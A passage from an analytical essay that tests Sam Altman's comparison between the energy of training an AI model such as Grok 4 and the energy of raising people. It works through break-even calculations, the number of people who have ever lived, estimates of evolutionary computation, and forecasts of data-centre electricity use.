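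Dividing by the number of answers also gives a one-line reply the same share of training energy as an afternoon of agent work. An alternative is to divide the training energy in proportion to running energy. If training and running use equal amounts of energy over a model's life, a coding prompt that takes 150 Wh to run (about the average in Zeke Hausfather's logs) has a training share of 150 Wh instead of 0.34 Wh. Both rules account for all the training energy, but the proportional rule makes more sense when some requests use hundreds of times as much computation as others.

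The energy used by the people who build a model should also be counted, but it adds little. The Noor study assumed that six scientists worked full time for six months, or about 6,000 hours in total, and used about 0.6 MWh for laptops and screens. At 310 Wh an hour for food and upbringing, the scientists themselves add 1.9 MWh, or 3% of the project's 59 MWh.

### The break-even number of answers

The formula also gives the number of answers after which a model has used no more energy than people would have used for the same work. If *F* is the model's one-off energy, *r* is its running energy per answer and *H* is a person's energy for the task, the break-even number *N* is

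*N* = *F* ÷ (*H* − *r*)

For a ten-minute task, *H* depends on which of the person's energy use is counted. The table uses Grok 4's final training run for *F* and 0.34 Wh for *r*.

| What counts for the person | Energy for ten minutes | Break-even number of answers | Time at 2.5 billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body and a share of the upbringing | 52 Wh | 6 billion | 2.4 days |
| Whole body | 17 Wh | 19 billion | 8 days |
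| Brain | 3.3 Wh | 104 billion | 6 weeks |
| Extra energy for hard thinking | 0.17 Wh | none | never |

Only the top row includes training for both. The other rows include the model's training but not the person's, which is close to the mismatch Altman called unfair. Even so, a model with ChatGPT's traffic breaks even within six weeks if all of the brain's energy use is counted. If only the extra energy for hard thinking is counted, the model never breaks even, because running it already takes more energy than that.

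A wider boundary favours the model. Spreading an American's 1,620 MWh over 80,000 working hours gives 3.4 kWh for ten minutes of work. At that rate, the 775 GWh of gas used to train Grok 4 breaks even after about 230 million answers, or a little over two hours of ChatGPT's traffic. Wealthy countries use so much energy per head that, by this measure, almost anything that saves working time looks efficient.

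The ten minutes have to be the time saved after writing the prompt and checking the answer. If those tasks take eight minutes, the person saves only two, and the break-even number in the top row rises from 6 billion to 31 billion.

### Early replacement, low traffic and wasted answers

The 0.34 Wh training share assumes that a model serves as many people as ChatGPT for a full year, which Grok 4 almost certainly didn't do. xAI's *Migration Guides* show that it retired the original Grok 4 from its service for developers on 15 May 2026, about ten months after release, and redirected requests to Grok 4.3. With ChatGPT's traffic, stopping after ten months would raise the training share only to 0.40 Wh. If Grok 4.3 builds on Grok 4's training, part of the training energy should be counted toward Grok 4.3's answers.

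Low traffic makes a bigger difference. Grok had about 117 million monthly users, according to a SpaceX filing that Social Media Today describes. If each sent as many messages as the average weekly ChatGPT user did in mid-2025, Grok received about 420 million messages a day. That estimate is probably too high, because monthly users include people who use the chatbot only once a month. At that rate, Grok would give about 130 billion answers in ten months, and the training share would rise to 2.4 Wh per answer, about seven times the energy used to generate the answer.

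Including development energy raises the per-answer figure again. If xAI divided its computing budget like the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, each answer's share of Grok 4's development is 11 to 25 Wh. Assigning all of that energy to one model is harsh, but if it were left out, it wouldn't be counted anywhere.

Many answers also save no time but still use energy. The next table shows how many answers would have to save ten minutes for the model to break even, assuming the rest save nothing.

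| Case | One-off energy per answer | Answers that must save ten minutes, counting the person's upbringing | The same, counting only the person's body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, ChatGPT's traffic for a year | 0.34 Wh | 1% | 4% |
| Final run, ChatGPT's traffic for ten months | 0.40 Wh | 1% | 4% |
| Final run, Grok's estimated traffic for ten months | 2.4 Wh | 5% | 16% |
| Development energy, Grok's estimated traffic for ten months | 11 to 25 Wh | 21% to 48% | 67% to impossible |
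| Final run, Grok's paying subscribers only, for ten months | about 150 Wh | impossible | impossible |

More than 70% of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, according to United Nations University. If the remaining 30% each saved ten minutes and the others saved none, Grok 4 would break even on its final run at Grok's estimated traffic. If development energy is also counted, Grok 4 would break even only if that energy was below about 2 TWh. This somewhat understates the time saved, because messages outside work can save time too. About one in ten messages involves tutoring, and a student who gets a clear explanation may save an hour. But people also chat for fun and ask for things they would never have spent ten minutes on.

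The bottom row is an extreme case that assumes only paying users used Grok 4, and at the same rate as ordinary ChatGPT users. Fortune (2026) reports that 1.9 million people, or 1.6% of Grok's users, pay for it. Under these assumptions, each answer's share of the training energy would exceed the energy a person uses in ten minutes, upbringing included. The true share was lower because free users had some access to Grok 4 and subscribers probably send more messages than average, but xAI hasn't published the numbers needed to calculate how much lower.

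A smaller model needs fewer answers to break even, but it may still not reach that number. Olmo 3's 12.3 GWh breaks even after about 240 million answers if each saves ten minutes and running energy is the same 0.34 Wh per answer. That takes eight months at a million answers a day. At 100,000 a day it takes six and a half years, by which time few people are likely to be using the model. Models that companies never release have no answers to spread their training energy over.

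### What else an upbringing produces

Energy per answer counts only the answers that a person's training makes possible. Training also gives a person the ability to keep learning, and Olin-Ammentorp describes this learning as happening within seconds, during sleep and over months of practice. The 100 Wh that an employee's body uses in an hour covers both doing the job and getting better at it.

A language model can use new information from a conversation, but this doesn't change its parameters. Storing the information permanently takes more training. Current methods generally adjust parameters throughout the model, while a brain learning from an experience changes mainly the connections involved in it. The logged training runs that turned Apertus 1.0 into Apertus 1.5 used about 1.1 GWh, as much energy as 65 people get from food by the age of 20.

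Copying is an advantage for the model here too, because every user gets the improved version at once. If a billion people each spent one minute learning something new, their bodies would use 1.7 GWh. Teaching people therefore takes less energy when only a few of them need to know something, such as how one factory's machines behave, while updating a model may take less when nearly everyone needs to know it.

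An upbringing also produces a body and the skill to use it. The 17 MWh covers growing and maintaining muscles as well as learning to walk, cook and catch a ball. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* describes language models' knowledge as disembodied, and notes that children learn language through constant interaction with other speakers, while models learn mainly by completing text. A model can control a robot, but a fair comparison would then include the energy used to build and run the robot and to train the model in movement.

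One upbringing produces somebody who knows a few languages and perhaps one profession well, whereas a frontier model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages. Matching that range might take 1,000 specialists. Their food up to the age of 20 would contain 17 GWh of energy, about a twentieth of what Grok 4's final training run used. The specialists could also look after patients and repair machines, but they could talk to only 1,000 people at a time, fewer than the model can.

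## Adding human evolution to the account

Altman counted the evolution of "the 100 billion people that have ever lived" toward the energy it takes to produce one person today. Raising that many people to age 20 would take about 1.7 million TWh of food, as much energy as the world now uses in ten years. But people also designed the chips that run language models and wrote the text that the models learn from, so AI depends on the same history, and counting it on both sides doesn't change the difference between a person and a model.

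### How many people have ever lived

Altman's 100 billion is a fair round number. The usual source is the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington. Its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births since 190,000 BCE, including those of the 8 billion people now alive. The 1995 original, *How many people have ever lived on earth?*, gave 105 billion.

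PRB's demographers estimate the population at a series of dates and assume that it grew at a constant percentage rate in between. If a population grows from *P*₁ to *P*₂ in *T* years, its members together live through

person-years = *T* × (*P*₂ − *P*₁) ÷ ln(*P*₂ ÷ *P*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the person-years by the birth rate gives the number of births. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, PRB has the population growing from 5 million to 300 million, which comes to 576 billion person-years. At 80 births a year per 1,000 people, that makes 46 billion births, about two-fifths of the total.

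The birth rate of 80 is an assumption. PRB thinks life expectancy averaged only about 10 years for most of human history, so people had to have many children for the species to survive. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, consider such short lives implausible and cite averages of over 30 years for hunter-gatherers and 28 for ancient Greece and Rome. In a population of steady size, the birth rate is one divided by the life expectancy. A life expectancy of 30 would therefore mean only 33 births per 1,000 people a year, which would reduce the 46 billion to 19 billion.

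PRB's prehistoric figures also seem to contain a mistake. For 50,000 to 8000 BCE, the formula gives about 11 billion births, but PRB's table has 1.1 billion. The lower number fits an older version of the estimate, in which humanity began in 50,000 BCE with two people. The figure for the period before 50,000 BCE looks too high, so correcting both figures would add only about 4 billion to the total.

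Other estimates vary more than that. Fabiano and Clare found seven estimates, ranging from 46 to 117 billion. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* divides person-years by life expectancy and gets 93 billion. It gets more than 140 billion with a cruder averaging method that a German teacher's pupils devised.

### The food of past generations

At 17 MWh each, 100 billion upbringings come to 1.7 million TWh, about 5.5 million times the 310 GWh estimated for Grok 4's final training run. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules in 2025, or about 167,000 TWh. The upbringings therefore took about as much energy in food as the world now gets from fuel and electricity in ten years.

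Many of the 100 billion died before 20, and many others lived far longer. A baby who died in its first year used at most 0.3 MWh, while someone who lived to 60 used about 50 MWh. Do the Math's *A Lifetime Ago* (2024) points out that infant deaths sharply lowered the average lifespan, and that people who survived adolescence could expect to live to about 60 even before farming.

Counting years of life instead of people solves both problems. PRB's population figures add up to about 2.1 trillion person-years, and a person who eats 2,000 kcal a day uses 0.85 MWh a year. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) starts at 50,000 BCE and gets a lower total, while Fabiano and Clare get a much higher one.

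| Basis of the count | Years of life | Energy in food | Years of the world's present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion upbringings of 20 years | 2.0 trillion | 1.7 million TWh | 10 |
| PRB's population figures | 2.1 trillion | 1.8 million TWh | 11 |
| Eukaryote Writes Blog | 1.65 trillion | 1.4 million TWh | 8 |
| Fabiano and Clare | 3.7 trillion | 3.1 million TWh | 19 |

The top two rows agree because PRB's figures imply that the average person ever born lived about 18 years, with early deaths nearly offsetting long lives.

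Fabiano and Clare's total is probably too high. They multiplied PRB's birth estimates, which assume very short lives, by much longer life expectancies. For 8000 BCE to 1 CE, that gives 1.2 trillion years of life, twice as many as PRB's population figures allow. They also included the years that people now alive can still expect to live.

Most of the 1.7 million TWh fed farmers and their families, and very little went to the ancestors who, as Altman put it, "learned not to get eaten by predators". The period before 8000 BCE makes up about 95% of the time since 190,000 BCE but only 8% of the person-years, because so few people were alive.

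Including fuel would make the total several times larger. If each person also used 5 MWh a year, the round figure assumed earlier for a low-income country, the 2.1 trillion person-years would take over 10 million TWh, or about 60 years of energy use at the world's present rate.

### Earlier species

Altman gives no reason to begin the count with *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors had brains, eyes and a fear of predators long before 190,000 BCE, so if evolution belongs in the account, their evolution does too.

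Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the energy that earlier species used, but sunlight gives a rough ceiling. It reaches the Earth at about 170,000 TW. If plants and algae store 0.1% of that, an assumed round number, they capture as much energy in about 14 months as 100 billion people ate while growing up, or 1.7 million TWh. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly a billion years. Counting everything that plants and algae stored in that time would multiply Altman's total by several hundred million.

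The closest published work counts computation instead of energy. In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra drafted a long report estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of Cotra's reference points was all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

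10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second for each = 10⁴¹ operations

The 10⁴ figure uses the rate for a nematode, a tiny worm, because most animals with neurons have been about that simple. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total as 10⁴⁵, but that matches Ege Erdil's later estimate, based on sunlight, rather than Cotra's.

Cotra's estimate also counts only the computation inside nervous systems, leaving out the oceans, weather and predators that drove natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt list several estimates of the computation needed to simulate those surroundings. The smallest estimate adds so little that the total stays at 10⁴¹ operations, while simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰.

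### Three premises

Altman meant the point seriously enough to repeat it. Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) reports that he said almost the same thing to Forbes India at the same summit. His argument needs three premises:

- People today owe their abilities to the lives and evolution of earlier people.
- If a result depended on something, the energy that went into it should count toward that result.
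- The energy account for AI includes no such history.

People today clearly owe their abilities to earlier people. A week before Altman spoke, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that models learn from trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He suggested that this is partly because a model starts from random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain already has its regions connected. If he is right, a child can become capable on 17 MWh of food partly because evolution has already set up some of the brain's connections.

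The number of people isn't a good measure of how much evolution took place. Eukaryote Writes Blog explains that evolution proceeds by generations, so a larger population makes useful mutations more likely but doesn't add generations. In *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, Johar reads Altman as talking about inherited knowledge, tools and institutions as well as biology. That reading suits the large recent populations better, but AI companies also use inherited knowledge and tools.

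The rule that everything a result depended on should count toward it goes too far. A loaf of bread depended on 10,000 years of farming, and a bicycle depended on the invention of the wheel. If the whole 1.7 million TWh were counted toward each loaf, bicycle and person, the total would be billions of times the energy that people actually used. As with the energy of parents and teachers, the shares have to add up to the actual total, and Altman offered no way of dividing it. People in the past also ate to stay alive, rather than to produce somebody in 2026, and would have done so if no one had ever built a computer.

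### A cost that people and AI share

AI's energy account should also include human evolution because, as Mark Tyson pointed out in Tom's Hardware, AI depended on it too, along with "the Renaissance, and so on". Others argued on social media that AI companies should count the energy used by everyone whose work ChatGPT learned from.

Accountants call this kind of shared expense a joint cost. A farmer who feeds sheep gets both wool and meat, and no measurement can show which grass went into the wool. Human history likewise produced both today's people and the things needed to build a language model, including writing, mathematics, electricity and billions of web pages.

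Human evolution contributed to a model's training text, because nobody could have written it without a body or an evolved ability to use language. One could object that most of the history still belongs to people alone, since a model inherits only the written record and not human bodies. But a person also makes no use of most of what earlier people learned, so if the account leaves out whatever a model doesn't directly use, it should do the same for a person.

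The effect of counting the history on both sides follows from simple algebra. Let *H* be the energy of the shared history, *M* the energy to train a model and *P* the energy to raise a person. The difference is

(*H* + *M*) − (*H* + *P*) = *M* − *P*

so *H* drops out. The ratio, (*H* + *M*) ÷ (*H* + *P*), gets closer to one as *H* grows. With Grok 4's final training run and the food in one upbringing, the results are:

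| Where the history counts | Model minus person | Model divided by person |
|---|---|---|
| On neither side | 310 GWh | 18,000 |
| On both sides | 310 GWh | 1.0000002 |
| On the human side only | −1.7 million TWh | 0.0000002 |

Counting the energy used in human evolution only for the person reverses the result, so that the person takes more energy than the model. Counting it for both makes the two totals almost equal, because the amount added to each is far larger than the difference between them. Neither method changes the 310 GWh that xAI had to supply.

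### Dividing the history among the living

Divided among the 8.2 billion people alive today, the total is about 200 MWh each, or 12 times the food energy used in raising that person. If the total is based on PRB's figure of 117 billion births, each person's share is nearer 250 MWh.

The same rule gives odd results at other dates. PRB estimates that there had been 55 billion births by the year 1, when 300 million people were alive. Each person's share would have been about 3,100 MWh, 12 times as much as today, even though people then had less accumulated knowledge to draw on. The share has fallen because the population has grown, which doesn't affect how much energy it takes to produce a capable person.

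Other rules are also defensible. Future people will benefit from the same history, so one could divide its energy among them too, though nobody knows how many there will be. Or one could assign each past person's food to that person, in which case each living person's total is only their own 17 MWh.

If AI models are included among the heirs of human evolution, a model's share of the energy depends on how many heirs it counts as. If Grok 4 counts as one, its share is 200 MWh, less than 0.1% of its training energy. If it counts as one heir per running copy or per user, the share could be thousands or millions of times larger.

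Another option is to count the energy of human history towards all work, whether a person or an AI does it. Spread over 80,000 working hours, 200 MWh adds about 420 Wh to a ten-minute task. The person's total for those ten minutes, including a share of the upbringing, rises from 52 Wh to about 470 Wh. With Grok 4's training spread over a year of ChatGPT's traffic, the total for an AI answer that replaces the same work rises from 0.68 Wh to about 420 Wh. AI's advantage shrinks from 77-fold to about 1.1-fold, although it still saves the same 51 Wh. If both sides included this energy, Altman's evolution claim would therefore make AI look worse on the measure that favours it most.

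Another reply to Altman is that no decision made now can recover the energy that past generations used. This is a good reason to leave that energy out of present decisions, but the same reasoning excludes Grok 4's finished training run and the upbringing of every adult alive. It leaves only the energy that people can still choose to use, such as the energy for the next answer or training run. For a single answer, this leads back to Altman's own test, which leaves out evolution.

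Evolutionary history matters when the question is how much energy it took for intelligence to first appear. But for that question, AI has no separate energy total that starts from zero, because its developers were already intelligent.

### Whether training resembles childhood or evolution

Altman's comparison also assumes that training a model has a human counterpart. If that counterpart is one person's childhood, Grok 4's final training run used 18,000 times as much energy. If it is the evolution of 100 billion people, evolution used about 5.5 million times as much energy as the run. Counting both evolution and one childhood barely changes the second result, because the childhood adds only one part in 100 billion to the total.

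Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He meant the version of evolution that is practical with present technology. He pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, an ability that evolution must have built in. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet. This gives the models built-in knowledge and some intelligence, which later training can build on.

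Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that evolution and pretraining pass on different things. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain. Patel therefore thinks evolution supplied a way to learn, which people use to acquire knowledge during life, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge directly. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems, and that models might do better with fewer facts.

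Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, with no exact human equivalent. That seems the most reasonable position, and it means no single human energy total is the right comparison for a training run.

Even if pretraining does the job of evolution, it starts with trillions of words of human language to copy, while evolution started with none. Karpathy stressed that models learn by imitating people. Comparing Grok 4's 310 GWh with the 1.7 million TWh is like comparing the energy needed to photocopy a book with the energy needed to write it.

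The analogy could also split a model's training in two, with pretraining as its evolution and post-training as its childhood. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 98 MWh, only about six times the energy a person gets from food by the age of 20, though larger models may differ. The match is loose here too, because much of post-training is reinforcement learning, and Karpathy doubts that people use that for intellectual tasks such as problem-solving. He also thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

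Cotra faced the same choice and estimated the two interpretations separately. Alongside the evolution estimate, the 2020 report has a "lifetime" estimate based on one brain from birth to age 32. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the brain figures suggest about 10²⁷ operations, which Cotra raised to a median of about 10²⁸, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ is ten trillion times that median. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5% and the evolution estimate 10%, and put most of the rest on estimates that combine the brain's processing power with the way AI models learn.

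These numbers can't settle the energy question, because a worm, a brain and a chip use enormously different amounts of energy per operation. Even the amount of computation in one childhood is uncertain. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half of the 10²⁷. But if a 20 W brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, as Olin-Ammentorp estimated, it performs fewer than 10²⁴ in 32 years, and Grok 4's training took roughly 700 to 7,000 times as much computation as the brain does in that time.

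## Whether the comparison answers concerns about AI's energy use

Altman's comparison of how efficiently a person and a model produce an answer doesn't address most of the concern, which is about how much energy AI adds to what the world already uses. People eat whether or not they ask a chatbot, so even a very efficient model doesn't reduce the food energy they need. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, roughly 7% of the energy in humanity's food, and their total is rising even though each answer takes less energy. Altman called concern about total use fair.

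### What an AI answer saves and adds

The additional energy of an AI answer is the energy the world uses when somebody asks for it, minus what the world would have used otherwise. Counting the user's food energy as saved exaggerates the savings. Suppose a writer needs an hour for a page, or 15 minutes with three chatbot drafts. At 150 W, her body and laptop use about 112 Wh in the 45 minutes saved, but two thirds of that is food energy, which she would use even if she weren't writing. AI could save it only if fewer people existed or people ate less.

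Hard thinking raises the body's power use by only about 1 W. Sparing her 45 minutes of it would save about 0.75 Wh of food energy, slightly less than the 0.9 Wh the three drafts use.

AI can, however, save the electricity and fuel that people use while they work. With a 50 W laptop, the result depends on what the writer does when the page is finished:

| | Pages | Laptop | Chatbot | Total | Per page |
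|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 50 Wh | none | 50 Wh | 50 Wh |
| With AI, then shuts the laptop | 1 | 12.5 Wh | 0.9 Wh | 13.4 Wh | 13.4 Wh |
| With AI, then writes three more pages | 4 | 50 Wh | 3.6 Wh | 53.6 Wh | 13.4 Wh |

AI uses the same energy per page in the last two rows, but it cuts total energy use by 73% in one and raises it by 7% in the other. The three extra pages may well be worth the 3.6 Wh they use, but that energy is still additional, and a figure for energy per page would not show it.

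Heating can matter more than the laptop. If she also switches off a 1 kW heater that she runs only while working, she saves another 750 Wh. In a shared office, the heating stays on for everyone else, so she saves no heating energy. If the University of Rhode Island's high estimate for GPT-5 is right, three drafts take 55 Wh, more than her laptop uses in the whole hour, so using AI in that office increases energy use even if she stops early.

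Heavy use of agents is more likely to increase total energy use. Zeke Hausfather's coding agents used about 3.0 kWh a day while he kept working at his own computer. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's use at about 29 kWh a day, so the agents added about a tenth of that. The same household would have to send a free chatbot more than 400 messages a day to increase its use by 1%.

Effects on the wider economy could be larger than any of this. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member countries on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. One percent of today's supply is about 1,700 TWh, over three times the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. Known uses of AI in industry, buildings and transport could also save more than 13 exajoules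 (3,600 TWh) a year by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them, though this is a potential saving, not a forecast. Ostrovsky points out that many such savings would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage energy systems, rather than from the language models Altman was defending.

### How much energy AI uses

No meter separately records the world's AI electricity use, so every total depends on what the analysts chose to count. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives 485 TWh for all data centres in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. This includes cooling and all non-AI work, such as email and video streaming. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's electricity use at 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres used 1.7% of it.

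The IEA's closest figure for AI alone covers AI-focused data centres, which have many specialised chips for training and running models. These centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The IEA expects their use to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or 17 GW on average.

Ostrovsky estimates for Epoch AI that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. This is consistent with the IEA's figure of 17 GW, which another year of 50% growth would raise to about 26 GW, or 228 TWh over a year if the draw were steady. Ostrovsky puts AI at a few percent of electricity use in the United States, below lighting at 8% and air conditioning at 12%.

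American data centres of all kinds use roughly 4.5% of the country's electricity, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). The country used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to government figures in the Arizona Daily Star, so 4.5% would be about 190 TWh. A Harvard-led study described in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) put the total at 82 TWh, but it counted only 403 data centres. The share is much higher when other computing is counted too. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) attributes about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024 to all computing, including data centres.

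The latest forecast made for the US government is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The estimate is based on planned shipments of computing equipment and the modelled electricity use of each device and its cooling. Since 649 TWh is 11.8% of 5,500 TWh, the percentage seems to assume that other electricity use will grow rapidly too. The government's short-term forecast for total US electricity use is 4,349 TWh in 2027, up 1.9% on 2026. If growth continued at that rate, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total in 2030.

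The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects far slower growth. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. Those figures exclude cooling, but adding a third for it would raise the lower one only to about 590 TWh, which is still less than the Berkeley researchers expect for 2030. The agreement between Berkeley and IEA is weaker evidence than it looks. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that IEA extended the Berkeley method to the rest of the world, so an error in the method would affect both estimates.

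National totals also don't show where the electricity is used. Data centres' share of Oregon's electricity rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020. In Memphis, gas turbines were installed at the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4. University of Tennessee researchers found that nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply after the turbines arrived. A favourable comparison between Grok 4 and 18,000 upbringings does not help the people breathing that air.

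### The food of all humanity

Eight billion people at 100 W each run on 800 GW of food, or about 7,000 TWh a year. Measured against that, AI is small:

| | Average power | Energy in a year | Compared with humanity's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 17 GW | about 150 TWh | 2% |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 485 TWh | 7% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2030 (IEA) | 53 GW | 465 TWh | 7% |
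| All data centres, 2030 (IEA) | 108 GW | 950 TWh | 14% |
| Food of 8 billion people | 800 GW | 7,000 TWh | 100% |

AI's 17 GW adds to the 800 GW of food energy that keeps people alive, which they would need even without computers. The larger human figure therefore doesn't offset any of AI's use, though a defender of Altman could cite it to say that humanity's thinking still takes far more energy than AI's. Food is also a small part of the energy people use, since the world's total energy supply is about 24 times as large.

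Yearly growth is more informative. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an average of 8 GW. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, and at 100 W each, those people need 7 GW of food energy. So data centres already add slightly more to the world's energy needs each year than population growth adds through food.

The totals are also closer in the United States. About 340 million Americans get 34 GW from food, while the country's data centres use about 22 GW on average. If the Berkeley estimate for 2030 is right, data centres will average 74 GW, more than twice what Americans get from food. Researchers cited by Marshall expect data centres to account for over 40% of the growth in American electricity demand over the next five years. The IEA puts the worldwide share at slightly less than 10% up to 2030.

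### Why the total grows as answers become more efficient

The total is a simple product:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres had done only the same kinds of task in 2025 as in 2024, a 50% rise in their electricity use would mean 15 times as many tasks. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would have to request five times as many tasks. The calculation is crude, since the same data centres also train models and people now use AI for tasks that need more energy. But it shows how total electricity use can rise even when the energy needed for a given task falls sharply.

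Economists call one version of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Suppose the price of a task falls in line with the energy it takes, and demand rises by a factor of *k*^ε when the price is divided by *k*. Total energy then changes by a factor of

*k*^(ε − 1)

The exponent ε is the price elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Greater efficiency reduces total energy use only if ε is below 1. If ε is 0.5, halving the energy per task leads to 1.4 times as many tasks, and total energy use falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, the same improvement leads to 2.8 times as many tasks, and total energy use rises by 41%.

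The IEA says efficiency gains in AI are fuelling wider adoption in this way. They probably are, but growth in use doesn't prove it. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, and much of that growth must be because the models improved and more people heard of them. Nobody seems to have measured ε for AI.

Efficiency may also fail to reduce electricity use because an advanced AI data centre costs far more than the electricity to run it. The IEA puts the cost of the data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, running that kilowatt nonstop for five years costs about $3,500, so the owner has a strong incentive to keep the equipment busy. If new software halves the energy per answer, the company will probably use the same chips to produce twice as many answers, or longer ones, as long as customers want them. Chips are also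 scarce, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the industry to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. In the short run, total electricity use may therefore depend more on how many chips factories can make than on the efficiency of each answer.

AI tasks are becoming more energy-intensive. IEA estimates that a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, which limits the energy that chat can use, but IEA notes that agents can keep running when no user is waiting. If all 8 billion people sent 100 messages a day at Altman's 0.34 Wh each, they would use about 100 TWh a year, a fifth of what data centres used in 2025. If everyone used coding agents as heavily as Hausfather did, with no gain in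 efficiency, the agents would need about 1,000 GW, more than the energy in all the food people eat. If only one person in ten did so, they would still need 100 GW.

The IEA finds the numbers puzzling. It calculated that 10 billion queries a day, four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of data centres' electricity, yet leading AI companies are each seeking tens of gigawatts of new capacity. Training, video, agents and business use must account for most of that capacity, but the companies that have published a figure per query haven't said how they will divide theirs. Altman's test therefore probably applies to only a small share of AI's energy use.

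More efficient technology still matters, because without it the same growth would take far more electricity. But the IEA already assumes large efficiency improvements in its forecast, and electricity use still nearly doubles. The EIA similarly assumes in one scenario that the average power of a server falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040. Total use keeps rising in that scenario too, because companies install more servers.

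### Counting American data centres

Better data on the total may come from a survey that EIA is preparing. EIA began with voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. In March, EIA (2026) announced that it had identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and would ask each about at least one site. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, the site, its servers and its cooling.

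In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) added that the pilot surveys would collect data on power generated on site, which matters for data centres that run on their own gas turbines. They would also cover power usage effectiveness, which shows how much electricity goes to cooling and power losses. The agency planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, then a mandatory national survey.

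EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to every American data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, an estimated 1,400 respondents a year. EIA would run the survey in 2027, collect figures for the previous year and publish them only in aggregate. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

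The definition of a data centre is broad. It includes separate buildings, marked-off parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the legal publisher JD Supra. The same report says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, one of its existing surveys.

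Such a count would replace estimates with reported consumption and could help settle disagreements like the one between EIA and Berkeley. It may not separate AI from other computing, though, since one building can do both, and the announced topics don't cover how much electricity went to training or how many answers a site produced. EIA would be measuring the total that worries people, but not providing the figures needed to check the comparison with humans.

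### Raising people as an end in itself

Some critics objected to the comparison itself, regardless of the numbers. *More Robotic Than the Robots*, a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, called it inhuman and questioned whether Altman realised that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". Sridhar Vembu of Zoho didn't want technology equated with people and wrote that technology should "quietly recede into the background", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

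Both remarks rest on an argument about purpose. xAI trained Grok 4 to answer questions and do work, so the energy used in training counts toward that work. Childhood is part of a person's life, and the food eaten during it serves the child even if the child never does any paid work, so counting that food as energy used to become "smart" assigns it a purpose it mostly didn't have.

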